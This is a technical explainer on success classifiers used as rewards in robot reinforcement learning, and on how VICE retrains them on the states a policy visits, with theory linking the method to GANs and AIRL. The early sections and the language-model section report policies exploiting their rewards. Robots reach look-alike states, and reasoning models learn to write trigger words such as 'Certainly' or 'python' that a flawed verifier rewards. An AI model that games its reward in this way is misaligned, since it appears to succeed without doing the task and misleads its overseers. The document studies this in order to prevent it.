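# Retraining success classifiers on the states a policy visits

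## Success classifiers as rewards and how policies exploit them

A success classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that scores how much a state looks like a finished task. Engineers train it on examples of success, such as photographs of a mug standing on its coaster, and use its score as the reward from which a robot learns, so they don't have to program a reward by hand. A well-known weakness is that the robot often learns to reach states that the classifier scores highly but a person would not consider successful. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on the states the robot visits, which is the core of a 2018 method called VICE (variational inverse control with events). Closely related methods exist in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy demonstrations.

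### Reinforcement learning and its reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state s (for a robot, typically a camera image), takes an action a (such as moving the gripper) and receives a numerical reward r(s). The agent chooses its actions using a policy π(a|s), which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more probable, with the aim of maximizing the expected total reward.

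A policy's visitation distribution, d_π(s), is the fraction of steps it spends in each state s, measured over many runs. The average reward per step is the sum of d_π(s) · r(s) over all states. If the reward function is fixed, training can raise this sum only by shifting d_π towards states where r is high, and the sum rises whether or not the high reward is justified.

### Rewards from examples of success

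Supplying the reward r is hard for a robot that works from camera images. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier projects built for this purpose: thermal cameras to track poured liquid, accelerometers to sense the position of a door, and motion capture to follow objects. Each new task needs new instruments. Providing pictures of the desired result is much easier. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which introduced VICE, points out that such examples show what outcome a person wants but not how to reach it, so the person need not know how to do the task. A classifier can also accept a range of outcomes that no single goal picture could show. In one of the Berkeley tasks, the robot could put a book in any of several empty slots on a shelf.

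In the basic method, an engineer collects states labelled y = 1 for success and y = 0 for everything else (the negative set), and trains a classifier on them to output p(success | s). The engineer then freezes the classifier and runs reinforcement learning with the reward r(s) = log p(success | s).

The logarithm has a theoretical and a practical justification. If success at each time step is a random event with probability p(success | s), the probability of success at every step of a trajectory is the product of these probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the total reward of a trajectory equals the log-probability of success at every step. In practice, the logarithm also helps guide the robot when it is far from the goal, because raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, and the log-probability often rises smoothly as the robot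 gets closer.

Some methods still use frozen classifiers. *PAKT* (2026), in which people teach a robot by guiding it physically, trains one for each task on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images. To label the images, an operator steers the robot and holds down a button while the task counts as done.

### False positives and exploitation

A classifier can score a state as a success when it isn't one (a false positive) or give a real success a low score (a false negative).

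False negatives and false positives affect training differently. A policy earns little reward at a false negative, so training moves it elsewhere, perhaps to other successes that the classifier recognises. It earns full reward at a false positive, so training makes it visit that state more often. The policy can then exploit the classifier by earning high reward at false positives instead of doing the task, which is why Singh and colleagues attribute exploitation to false positives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of error directly in simulated game environments, using artificial reward models that made one kind or the other. False positives lowered the final score more.

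Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot at Berkeley that was trained to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's output as the reward. After training, the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still not on the marker. The robot had learned to move its arm in a peculiar way, into a position that was missing from the classifier's negative examples. This single case does not show how often the failure happens. But Singh and colleagues also trained policies on a fixed classifier in three real-robot tasks (pushing a mug, draping a cloth and shelving a book), and the success rate was 0% in all three, over ten trials each. Exploitation may not explain every one of those failures, since a reward can also vary too little to learn from.

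### Why a small average error gives little protection

High accuracy on held-out images does not guarantee that a classifier will be accurate during training, because the test score weights each state by how common it is in the test set, and training replaces that weighting with d_π. Suppose one test image in a thousand is a false positive. If the arm can reach such a state and stay there, nearly all of the trained policy's time steps can be false positives, and the 99.9% test score is no evidence against this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the same applies to the reward models behind chatbots, because optimisation concentrates where the error is large and positive, even if the model is accurate on average.

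Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best possible policy would. Regret could come close to its maximum even when only a limited number of states had a wrong reward, the environment was easy to move around in, and the agent reasoned explicitly about possible errors. They also considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, which would rule the problem out, but this assumption fails in the cases that matter, where a worthless state earns the top reward.

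These are worst-case results. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a specific case in *CriticHack*, where they trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a frozen model that scores camera frames against a written instruction. On runs of the untrained policy, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that figure dropped to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because wrong-drawer runs made up only about a sixth of all failures, and most of the others made little progress and scored low.

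Over 120 trials per condition on a physical arm, training then raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete reached 20.0% success with 10.0% wrong-drawer failures, so the learned reward caused most of the increase in wrong-drawer failures. RoboReward, a rival model, shares Robometer's weakness. It often gave its top score when the robot handled the wrong object, according to *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced Robometer.

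The drawer result has a simple explanation. Suppose training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then reweights every trajectory τ by its exponentiated reward:

π_β(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

When the penalty is strong enough that the policy changes only a little, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all runs of π₀. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both far above the overall mean of 0.32, so both became more frequent. A false positive therefore only has to score higher than the policy's current average, even if it scores lower than a real success. Early in training that average is low, because the policy mostly does very little.

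In a second task, stacking a cube next to a decoy, a version of this rule correctly predicted before training began which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-cube stacks. These rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

### Why more negative examples are not enough

A classifier can fail on states it never saw, and Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed set of negative examples prevents exploitation only if it covers the entire state space. That is infeasible for camera images. Their robot's images were 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers per state, and a single training run can pass through tens or hundreds of thousands of states. It is also unclear how to choose a good sample, because states from random movement are easy to collect but a trained policy goes to places that random movement seldom reaches.

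Practitioners choose their negatives by hand instead. For inserting a memory module into a circuit board, the *PAKT* data include modules pushed only partway in, seated unevenly, or touching the wrong slot. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes recording additional false positives for some tasks. Hand-picking negatives probably works well enough when the task is narrow and the arm has little room to move, but an engineer still has to guess before training which states the policy will visit.

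### The same problem in language models

The most controlled recent evidence comes from language models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to reason, with a verifier (a program or second model) that checks each answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0. A verifier judges text rather than camera images, but like a frozen success classifier, it usually stays fixed during training and produces both false positives and false negatives.

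In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect verifier and tested how they affected training. The task was arithmetic with long decimals. Some errors were random. Others were systematic, meaning that a feature of the answer, such as a particular word, triggered them. The figures below give the percentage of single attempts that were correct on 500 new questions after training. Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

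| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The "Certainly" verifier made learning level off. The models learned to open with that word and otherwise did mostly sound arithmetic, but once nearly every answer earned the reward, they had little left to learn from. The "python" verifier caused collapse because the models learned to write code, which they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number.

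The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. The outcome depended more on whether the model could produce the trigger and on what came along with it. A different Qwen model that never wrote "python" learned as if the verifier were flawless.

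Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Some of the errors they cover were not introduced deliberately. In one such case, a language model served as the judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:". The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

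Natural false positives can also be nearly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small programming models on 250 tasks, rewarding one group for passing the original tests (about three per task) and another for passing roughly a hundred stricter ones. Many wrong programs passed the original tests, which inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Yet the two groups ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks, and false positives did not become more common during training. The wrong programs were varied, and the untrained models already wrote similar ones. When a model's attempts at a task included both correct programs and wrong ones that passed, both earned the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong ones. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models or longer runs might still learn to exploit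 the weaker tests.

A robot arm with a continuous range of positions can probably reach many states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes, and an engineer cannot list them in advance. Fu and colleagues proposed adding the states the current policy visits to the negative set and retraining the classifier on them as the policy learns. A false positive should then lose its reward soon after the policy begins to visit it.

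## The retraining loop step by step

VICE needs no hand-labelled negatives. A person supplies the success examples, and the policy produces everything else. Starting from an untrained policy and an untrained classifier, the program repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to tell the success examples (label 1) from the visited states (label 0).
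3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, using the new classifier's score as the reward.

Step 2 is logistic regression, the standard way to fit a yes-or-no probability. If D(s) is the classifier's score for state s, training minimises

L = − mean of log D(s) over success examples − mean of log(1 − D(s)) over visited states

A visited state adds a lot to this loss when its score is close to 1. A false positive therefore has little effect on the classifier while the policy rarely visits it, and a large effect once the policy visits it often. The loop labels every visited state "not success" without anyone checking, even if the robot has just done the task.

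In Fu and colleagues' simulated tasks, each round used 5,000 or 10,000 new time steps. Training ran for 150 to 1,000 rounds, for a total of 750,000 to 10 million time steps per task.

### One round by hand

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a coaster, and its world has only three states. At the start, the mug stands to one side. In the real success, it stands on the coaster. In the look-alike, it stands on the table just in front of the coaster and hides it from the camera. The classifier works from two features of the picture:

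score = σ(b + w₁ · overlap + w₂ · low)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. "Overlap" is 1 when the mug covers the coaster in the picture, as it does in both the success and the look-alike. "Low" is 1 only in the look-alike, where the mug's base sits below the coaster's front edge.

Earlier training used only the start state as a negative and left b = −2.94, w₁ = 5.89 and w₂ = 0. No training picture had "low" equal to 1, so w₂ stayed at its initial value of 0. The start scores 0.05, and the success and the look-alike both score 0.95.

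The look-alike is easier to reach, so a policy trained on these scores mostly goes there. In 100 time steps it spends 50 at the start, 45 at the look-alike and 5 at the real success. All 100 states become negatives, and the classifier trains on them and 100 success examples. The table gives the scores under gradient descent on the average loss over the 200 examples, with a learning rate of 1.

| State | Before | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Fully retrained |
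|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Real success | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Look-alike | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0 |

The real success loses score at first because it shares the "overlap" feature with the look-alike. As w₂ becomes more negative, the classifier separates the two and the real success regains score. After ten steps, the log-probability reward has fallen from −0.05 to −0.28 at the real success and from −0.05 to −0.89 at the look-alike. The next policy update therefore favours the real success, provided the policy reaches it often enough to learn how to get there.

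The last column uses a counting rule from *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). If a classifier can fit each state separately, a state that appears g times among the success examples and n times among the negatives ends up with the score g/(n + g). The look-alike scores 0/45 and the success scores 100/105.

The correction works only if the classifier has a feature that separates the two states. Without the feature "low", both states would score 100/150, or 0.67, however long the training lasted.

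### Earlier systems

Discriminators supplied rewards before VICE. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, a discriminator compares the policy's states and actions with those of full demonstrations. Then, at almost the same time, two groups replaced the demonstrations with examples of the finished result.

The earlier of the two systems was AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), described by Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). They presented it at a workshop on 1 May 2018, a few weeks before VICE appeared, under the title *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*. AGILE trains a discriminator to distinguish goal states in a fixed dataset from the policy's most recent 100,000 states, excluding the highest-scoring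 ones. Each state is paired with an instruction, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. Meanwhile, the policy learns from a reward of 1 in any state the discriminator scores above 0.5, and 0 elsewhere.

AGILE was designed for following many instructions in a small grid world, while VICE was designed for one task at a time and gives its reward a probabilistic interpretation.

### Success as an event

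Fu and colleagues treat success as an event that either happens or doesn't at each time step. If p_t is the probability that it happens at step t, given the robot's state and action, the reward is log p_t, as with a frozen classifier. The robot never has to observe the event. It only needs an estimate of its probability, which suits a camera-based robot that has no sensor for "task done". An engineer still has to decide when the event should happen, and Fu and colleagues offer three options, which they call queries:

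- **ALL**: the event should happen at every time step. This suits continuous tasks such as keeping a unicycle upright.
- **AT**: the event should happen at one chosen time step, for instance the last.
- **ANY**: the event should happen at least once, at whatever time.

The choice between ALL and ANY can reverse which behaviour is best. Suppose one run has success probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 over three steps, and another has 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. ALL multiplies the probabilities, so the steady run scores higher, at 0.125 against 0.009. Under ANY, the run with the peak scores higher, at 0.919 against 0.875.

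ALL leads to ordinary reinforcement learning on the summed log-probabilities, plus a bonus for varied actions. AT is the same except that only the chosen step earns a reward. ANY needs a different rule for passing value back from later steps to earlier ones:

Q(s_t, a_t) = log( p_t + (1 − p_t) · E[exp V(s_{t+1})] )

Q is the log-probability of at least one success from step t to the end of the run, V is the corresponding value of a state before the robot has chosen an action, and E averages over possible next states. The first term covers success now, and the second covers failure now followed by success later. For the run with the peak, we can calculate the probability of at least one success from each step onward by working backwards. It is 0.1 at the last step, 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.91 at the middle step, and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.91 = 0.919 at the first step.

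Fu and colleagues compared ANY with ALL on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, with event probabilities set by hand. The block's average distance from the target was nearly the same (0.61 under ANY and 0.59 under ALL), but its closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. The difference in closest approach is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because there were five trials with a spread of about 0.2.

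The query also determines what kind of success examples a person should supply. For ALL, the examples should be states from entire successful runs, which requires full demonstrations. For ANY, they should be states from the moment the task is first complete, which is roughly what a photograph of the finished task shows. According to the derivation for ANY, these examples should be compared only with the state in each policy run where success first occurs, but the published algorithm uses every state of the run.

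### Reusing old experience

The 2018 version of VICE is on-policy, so it needs a new batch of experience for every update. This adds up to millions of time steps, which are easy to collect in simulation but not on a physical arm. Singh and colleagues therefore built an off-policy version, which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. It trained real robots in one to four hours.

Their version uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that predicts future reward. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the actions varied. The robot stores each state, action and next state in a replay buffer, and both networks train on random batches from it.

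The program computes rewards with the latest classifier each time it draws a batch from the buffer, rather than storing them there. When retraining lowers a look-alike's score, the rewards for all stored visits to it also fall, so the policy can learn to avoid it without visiting it again.

The classifier also takes its negatives from the replay buffer, which changes what it learns. The buffer contains states from every policy so far, whereas the original method compares success examples with states from the current policy. Importance weights would correct for this by weighting each stored state by its frequency under the current policy divided by its frequency in the buffer. A state that takes up 20% of the current policy's time but 2% of the buffer would get a weight of 10.

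These ratios are hard to estimate for camera images, and large weights make training erratic. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had the same problem in imitation learning and reported that their algorithm worked well without the weights. Singh and colleagues also dropped them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) cautions that success is no longer guaranteed without them, especially when the data in the buffer differ greatly from what the current policy does. Such a mismatch is most likely when the policy has changed a lot, for example after abandoning a look-alike it had visited for many rounds.

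A second change adds actions to the success examples. VICE's classifier includes the probability of the robot's action in its formula, so each example needs an action as well as an image, but a photograph provides only the image. Singh and colleagues feed the photograph to the current policy and sample an action from its output. They argue that this leaves the end point of training unchanged, because by then the policy acts as an expert would.

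The method also uses mixup, which smooths the classifier by blending pairs of training images and their labels. An image made of 70% success photograph and 30% buffer image gets the label 0.7. Ordinary neural classifiers often jump from near 0 to near 1 over a small change in the image, so the robot gets little signal about whether it is getting closer to success. Training on blends encourages a more gradual rise. Mixup helped greatly in simulated door opening and ball picking but slightly hurt in pushing, so it isn't a safe default for every task.

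### Three kinds of negative set

Descriptions of the retraining loop often leave out how long a visited state stays in the negative set. The mug example shows how the three main possibilities differ.

An engineer collects a **fixed set** of negatives before training and never changes it. *PAKT* works this way. Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a baseline that also does, using negatives from a policy acting at random. If the set contains no examples of the look-alike, the look-alike keeps its score of 0.95 throughout training.

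When the negatives come only from the current policy's states, each round's negatives replace those of the round before, as in the original VICE algorithm. The look-alike makes up 45% of the negatives while the policy visits it often. Once the policy stops visiting it, the look-alike is no longer among the negatives, so nothing in the data keeps its score low, and updates for other images can push the score back up.

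**All states visited so far.** Off-policy VICE keeps every state in its buffer, so the look-alike stays among the negatives, but its share shrinks as the buffer grows. After 100 rounds of 100 steps, those 45 visits are 0.45% of the buffer, and a batch with 128 negatives contains one of them only about half the time. New false positives also start with a small share. If the buffer already holds 20,000 states and the robot spends its next 1,000 steps at a new look-alike, that look-alike accounts for about six of the 128 negatives.

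Later papers tend to describe VICE as the cumulative version. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, describes VICE as adding all visited states to the training set, and Li and colleagues describe a negative set that grows each round. But in Fu and colleagues' original pseudocode, the classifier trains only on the latest batch. AGILE falls in between, since its buffer drops the oldest states when it is full.

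Other systems also retrain the classifier but get the labels differently. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts VICE with HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system whose developers add examples to correct the classifier's errors. This avoids labelling real successes as failures, but a person has to notice the errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), each new episode joins the positives if it succeeded and the negatives if it failed, and the discriminator only adds guidance to an existing reward. Labelling episodes this way requires a reliable test of success, which VICE was designed to do without.

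### Other design choices

**Balance.** Visited states far outnumber success examples. Singh and colleagues' book-shelving robot had 80 success images and took about 19,000 time steps. If these data were pooled, successes would make up only 0.4% of them, and a classifier could achieve a low loss by scoring everything near zero. AGILE and *MURAL* instead draw equal numbers of success examples and visited states. With the robot's data, this would use each success image about 240 times as often as each visited state, so the classifier might memorise the images instead of learning what they have in common.

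**Update ratio.** Singh and colleagues tried training the classifier for 5, 10 and 100 steps per 1,000 time steps of robot experience, with 256 examples per step. Ten steps worked well in almost all cases, though five was slightly better in one. The mug example suggests a reason to stop early. After ten steps, the look-alike still scores well above the start, so the reward continues to lead the robot towards the coaster. After full retraining, both score zero, so the reward no longer shows a robot at the start that the look-alike is closer to the goal. With too few steps, however, the policy can keep exploiting a false positive for several rounds.

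The number of success examples in the positive set varies widely between papers. Fu and colleagues used 500 success states for a simulated four-legged robot, 1,000 for a maze and 10,000 for pushing an object. AGILE did best with more than 100,000, but these covered 990 instructions, roughly 100 for each. Singh and colleagues started with 10 images per simulated task and 80 per real one. In their full method, the robot also shows a person the highest-scoring state since the last query, and the state joins the positives if the person labels it a success. A run on a real robot involved 25 to 75 such queries. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) uses the last few states of each recorded demonstration as success examples, so nobody has to photograph the goal separately.

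**The reward formula.** Two common ways of turning a score D into a reward have opposite side effects. The reward log D is never positive, so if an episode can end early and the steps after its end count as zero, the policy can gain by ending it, whether or not the task is done. The reward −log(1 − D), which *Self-Improving Robots* uses, is never negative, so the policy can gain by lingering near the goal without finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues showed the second effect in a three-state world, where going back and forth once before finishing earned more than going straight to the goal. As a remedy, they had the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing it at zero.

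## What the retrained classifier estimates and its link to generative adversarial training

In the mug example, a state that appeared g times among the success examples and n times among the negatives scored g/(n + g). This score depends on how often the robot has visited the state, so the classifier can't simply be estimating whether the mug is on the coaster. The same fraction, written with probabilities instead of counts, is a standard result about networks that generate images, and most of the theory behind VICE starts from it.

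### The optimal classifier

Suppose the program trains on balanced data, with as many visited states as success examples. Let p₊(s) be the share of the success examples that show state s. As before, d_π(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends there. State s then contributes

−p₊(s) · log D(s) − d_π(s) · log(1 − D(s))

to the training loss. If the classifier can fit each state separately, the loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to D(s) is zero, which means p₊(s)/D(s) = d_π(s)/(1 − D(s)). Solving for D(s) gives the optimal classifier:

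D*(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + d_π(s))

The optimal classifier's odds, D*/(1 − D*), equal the density ratio p₊(s)/d_π(s), which is how common a state is among the success examples divided by how common it is in the negative set. The log-odds are therefore log p₊(s) − log d_π(s).

D*(s) is the probability that a state picked from the mixed training data came from the success examples, not the probability that the task is done in that state. A classifier trained on hand-labelled images, such as the one in *PAKT*, comes closer to estimating whether the task is done, because a person judged each state. In the retraining loop, the label depends only on where the state came from.

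Suppose every success example shows the same state G, so p₊(G) = 1. While the policy spends 10% of its time at G, the optimal score there is 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. Once the policy has learned the task and spends 90% of its time there, the score is 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53, although G is as good as before. The log-odds fall from 2.30 to 0.11.

G still scores higher than every other state, because a state with no success examples scores zero no matter how rarely the policy visits it. The fall in G's score matters when the policy can avoid being in any state, such as by ending the episode, or when it often reaches a kind of success that is rare among the examples.

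The formula gives 0/0 for a state that is neither among the examples nor visited by the policy. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014), which contains the original derivation, notes that the discriminator need not be defined there. A look-alike that the policy has not yet found is such a state. Its score depends only on how the network generalises, and a high score adds nothing to the loss, so even an optimal classifier can have false positives in states the policy has not visited.

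Using k visited states per success example lowers the log-odds by log k everywhere, which doesn't change the ranking of states, but changing which states are used as negatives can. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for language models in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, where a discriminator's score rewards a student model for resembling a teacher. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the current student does the reverse. With only the current student's answers as negatives, A's optimal score exceeds B's by log 16, or 2.77. If half the negatives come from earlier students that gave both answers equally often, the gap is 2.01.

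The same applies to the replay buffer in off-policy VICE. If G makes up 30% of the buffer but the current policy spends 90% of its time there, the optimal score is 1/1.3 = 0.77, instead of the 1/1.9 = 0.53 that the current policy's states would give.

### Why success examples do not fix the probability of success

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, show that no method can recover the probability of success from success examples and robot experience alone. By Bayes' rule,

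p(success | s) = p₊(s) · p(success) / p_U(s)

Here p_U(s) is how often the person who collected the examples was in state s, successfully or not, and p(success) is that person's overall success rate. We can estimate p₊ from the examples, but not p_U.

Suppose a person supplies 80 photographs of a mug in the middle of the coaster and 20 of a mug overlapping the coaster's edge. If the person saw the edge position only those 20 times, they counted it as a success every time. If they saw it 200 times, they counted it as a success 10% of the time. The photographs could be identical in both cases.

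Combining Bayes' rule with the density ratio shows what the classifier's odds contain:

p₊(s)/d_π(s) = [p(success | s)/p(success)] · [p_U(s)/d_π(s)]

The odds are proportional to the probability of success only if the last factor is the same for every state, which means the policy visits states in the same proportions as the person did. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, VICE and similar methods rely on this assumption without stating it. In a retraining loop, the assumption could hold only briefly, because d_π changes every round but p_U stays fixed.

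They give the example of a tidying robot that mostly works at the lowest shelf, while the person usually puts objects on a higher shelf at eye level. If the high shelf accounts for 90% of the success examples but 10% of the robot's placements, and the low shelf for 10% and 90%, the classifier's odds of success are 81 times as high for the high shelf as for the low one. This holds even if the person considers both shelves equally good and the robot can barely reach the high one.

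Eysenbach and colleagues also consider a cautious alternative, in which the policy has to do well under the worst possible p_U. This means minimising the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√d_π(s) − √p₊(s))² over all states. The policy should then spread its visits across the success examples instead of always choosing the easiest one. In a simple navigation task with two groups of success states, a version of their method trained on fixed data went straight to the nearer group, while a version that kept collecting data with the current policy visited both.

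### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. Training alternates between the two, so the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The optimal discriminator has the formula derived above, with photographs in place of success examples and generated images in place of visited states.

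Goodfellow and colleagues put this optimal discriminator back into the generator's objective. The generator then minimises

−log 4 + 2 · JS(p_data, p_g)

where p_data is the distribution of photographs, p_g is the distribution of generated images, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. To compute it, one takes the midpoint m = (p_data + p_g)/2, measures how far each distribution is from m using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖m) = Σ p · log(p/m), and averages the two results. The JS divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, or 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap.

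In the example with a single success state, the JS divergence between d_π and p₊ falls from 0.53 to 0.04 as the policy's time at G rises from 10% to 90%. If the two distributions matched exactly, the discriminator could do no better than chance at telling them apart. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes this as the equilibrium of the game, with D = 0.5 everywhere.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) stresses that this interpretation requires an optimal discriminator. In robot learning, the discriminator usually isn't optimal. In the mug example, the look-alike still scored 0.41 after ten training steps, although its optimal score was 0. The theory also describes where the game could settle, but doesn't guarantee that alternating updates will get there.

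### From images to robot behaviour

GAIL applied the GAN to imitation learning. The policy acts as the generator, producing states and actions instead of images. It has to match the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often each combination of state and action occurs, usually with less weight on later steps. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) summarises GAIL as minimising the JS divergence between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures, minus a bonus for varied actions.

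| Method | Examples labelled 1 | Generator | How the generator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Photographs | Network that produces images | Gradients passed back through the discriminator |
| GAIL | States and actions from full demonstrations | Policy | Reinforcement learning on the discriminator's score |
| AIRL | States and actions from full demonstrations | Policy | Reinforcement learning, with a discriminator that has a reward built into it |
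| VICE | States and actions from moments of success | Policy | As in AIRL, with a choice of query |

AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) is the method on which VICE builds, and its discriminator is described below.

The analogy with GANs has limits. In a GAN, the program can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the discriminator's score, and how changing each weight of the generator would affect each pixel. A robot's weights affect the next camera image through motors, friction and contact, and the program has no formula for these. The policy therefore has to learn by trial and error, with the discriminator's score as its reward. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL can learn a usable reward from as few as 200 demonstration steps, but the policy may need up to 25 million steps of its own experience. Ma and colleagues also use the discriminator's score as a reward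 when training language models, because text consists of separate words or word pieces that can't change gradually.

A GAN's generator can also produce each image independently, whereas each state a policy visits depends on the ones before it, as *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) points out. The robot has to cross the table before the mug can be on the coaster. If the crossing takes 40 of 100 time steps, even a perfect policy spends only 60% of its time at G, so the optimal score at G can't fall below 1/1.6 = 0.63, and the JS divergence can't fall below 0.16. States on the way keep a score of zero, although the robot must pass through them.

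So when the examples are photographs of the finished task, the policy generally can't match p₊ or reach the equilibrium where D = 0.5 everywhere. Eysenbach and colleagues call one of their own theorems "quite weak" for this reason. It assumes an exact match, which would require the policy to spend every time step in a success state. With full demonstrations, a match is possible in principle because the examples include the approach as well as the result.

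Exact matching is also undesirable when examples are few. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) observes that in a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations misses most of what the expert might do, and a policy that matched them exactly would have to avoid everything they left out. The problem is extreme for camera images, because probably no frame the robot records will match any of 80 success photographs pixel for pixel. The classifier that fits the training data best therefore gives 1 to the photographs and 0 to every frame from the robot, which makes it useless as a reward. The loop works only if the network can't or doesn't fit the data that closely, and gives similar scores to similar images.

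### What VICE's formula adds

If an ordinary discriminator reached 0.5 everywhere, its score would no longer distinguish good behaviour from bad. VICE avoids this with a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert seems to be pursuing. A common version assumes that the expert's probability of producing a trajectory grows with the exponential of the trajectory's total reward. Calculating that probability requires summing over all possible trajectories, and a robot has far too many for this to be feasible.

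Chelsea Finn and colleagues showed in 2016 that a GAN can avoid computing this sum directly. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. The discriminator has the form

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ))

where f is a learned function and π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ. Training the discriminator then fits f as a reward, and the policy supplies samples for estimating the sum.

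Fu, Luo and Levine found that whole trajectories gave too noisy a signal. On a simulated four-legged robot with 50 demonstrations, the trajectory version scored 461, against 1,538 for the expert. Their own method, AIRL, uses single steps:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

AIRL scored 1,239 on the same robot, and GAIL scored 1,359. VICE keeps AIRL's formula but replaces the demonstrations with success examples.

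Under this formula, f can differ between actions even when the discriminator's output D does not. If D = 0.5 everywhere, exp f must equal π(a|s), so f = log π(a|s). Suppose the policy at equilibrium pushes the mug with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. D is 0.5 for both actions, but f is −0.11 for pushing and −2.30 for waiting. A reward based on f can therefore still guide a policy when the discriminator does no better than chance.

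Algebra also gives log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s). A policy that maximises this difference maximises f plus a bonus for varied actions, as in VICE's ALL query.

Singh and colleagues write that f recovers log p(success | s, a) when training converges. The derivation in the appendix to Fu and colleagues' VICE paper shows what this claim requires:

- The success examples include actions and come from someone who behaves as the chosen query prescribes.
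- Before success is taken into account, every action is equally likely.
- A learned constant absorbs the unknown scale, so f can match the log-probability only up to a constant.
- The policy visits states as often as a policy acting at random would.
- Training reaches the optimum, with a network flexible enough to represent it.

The condition on visited states is plainly false for a trained policy, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the connection approximate. Its effect follows from the optimal classifier. With the states that the policy really visits, the negatives have density d_π(s) · π(a|s), and setting the two expressions for D equal gives

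f(s, a) = log p₊(s, a) − log d_π(s)

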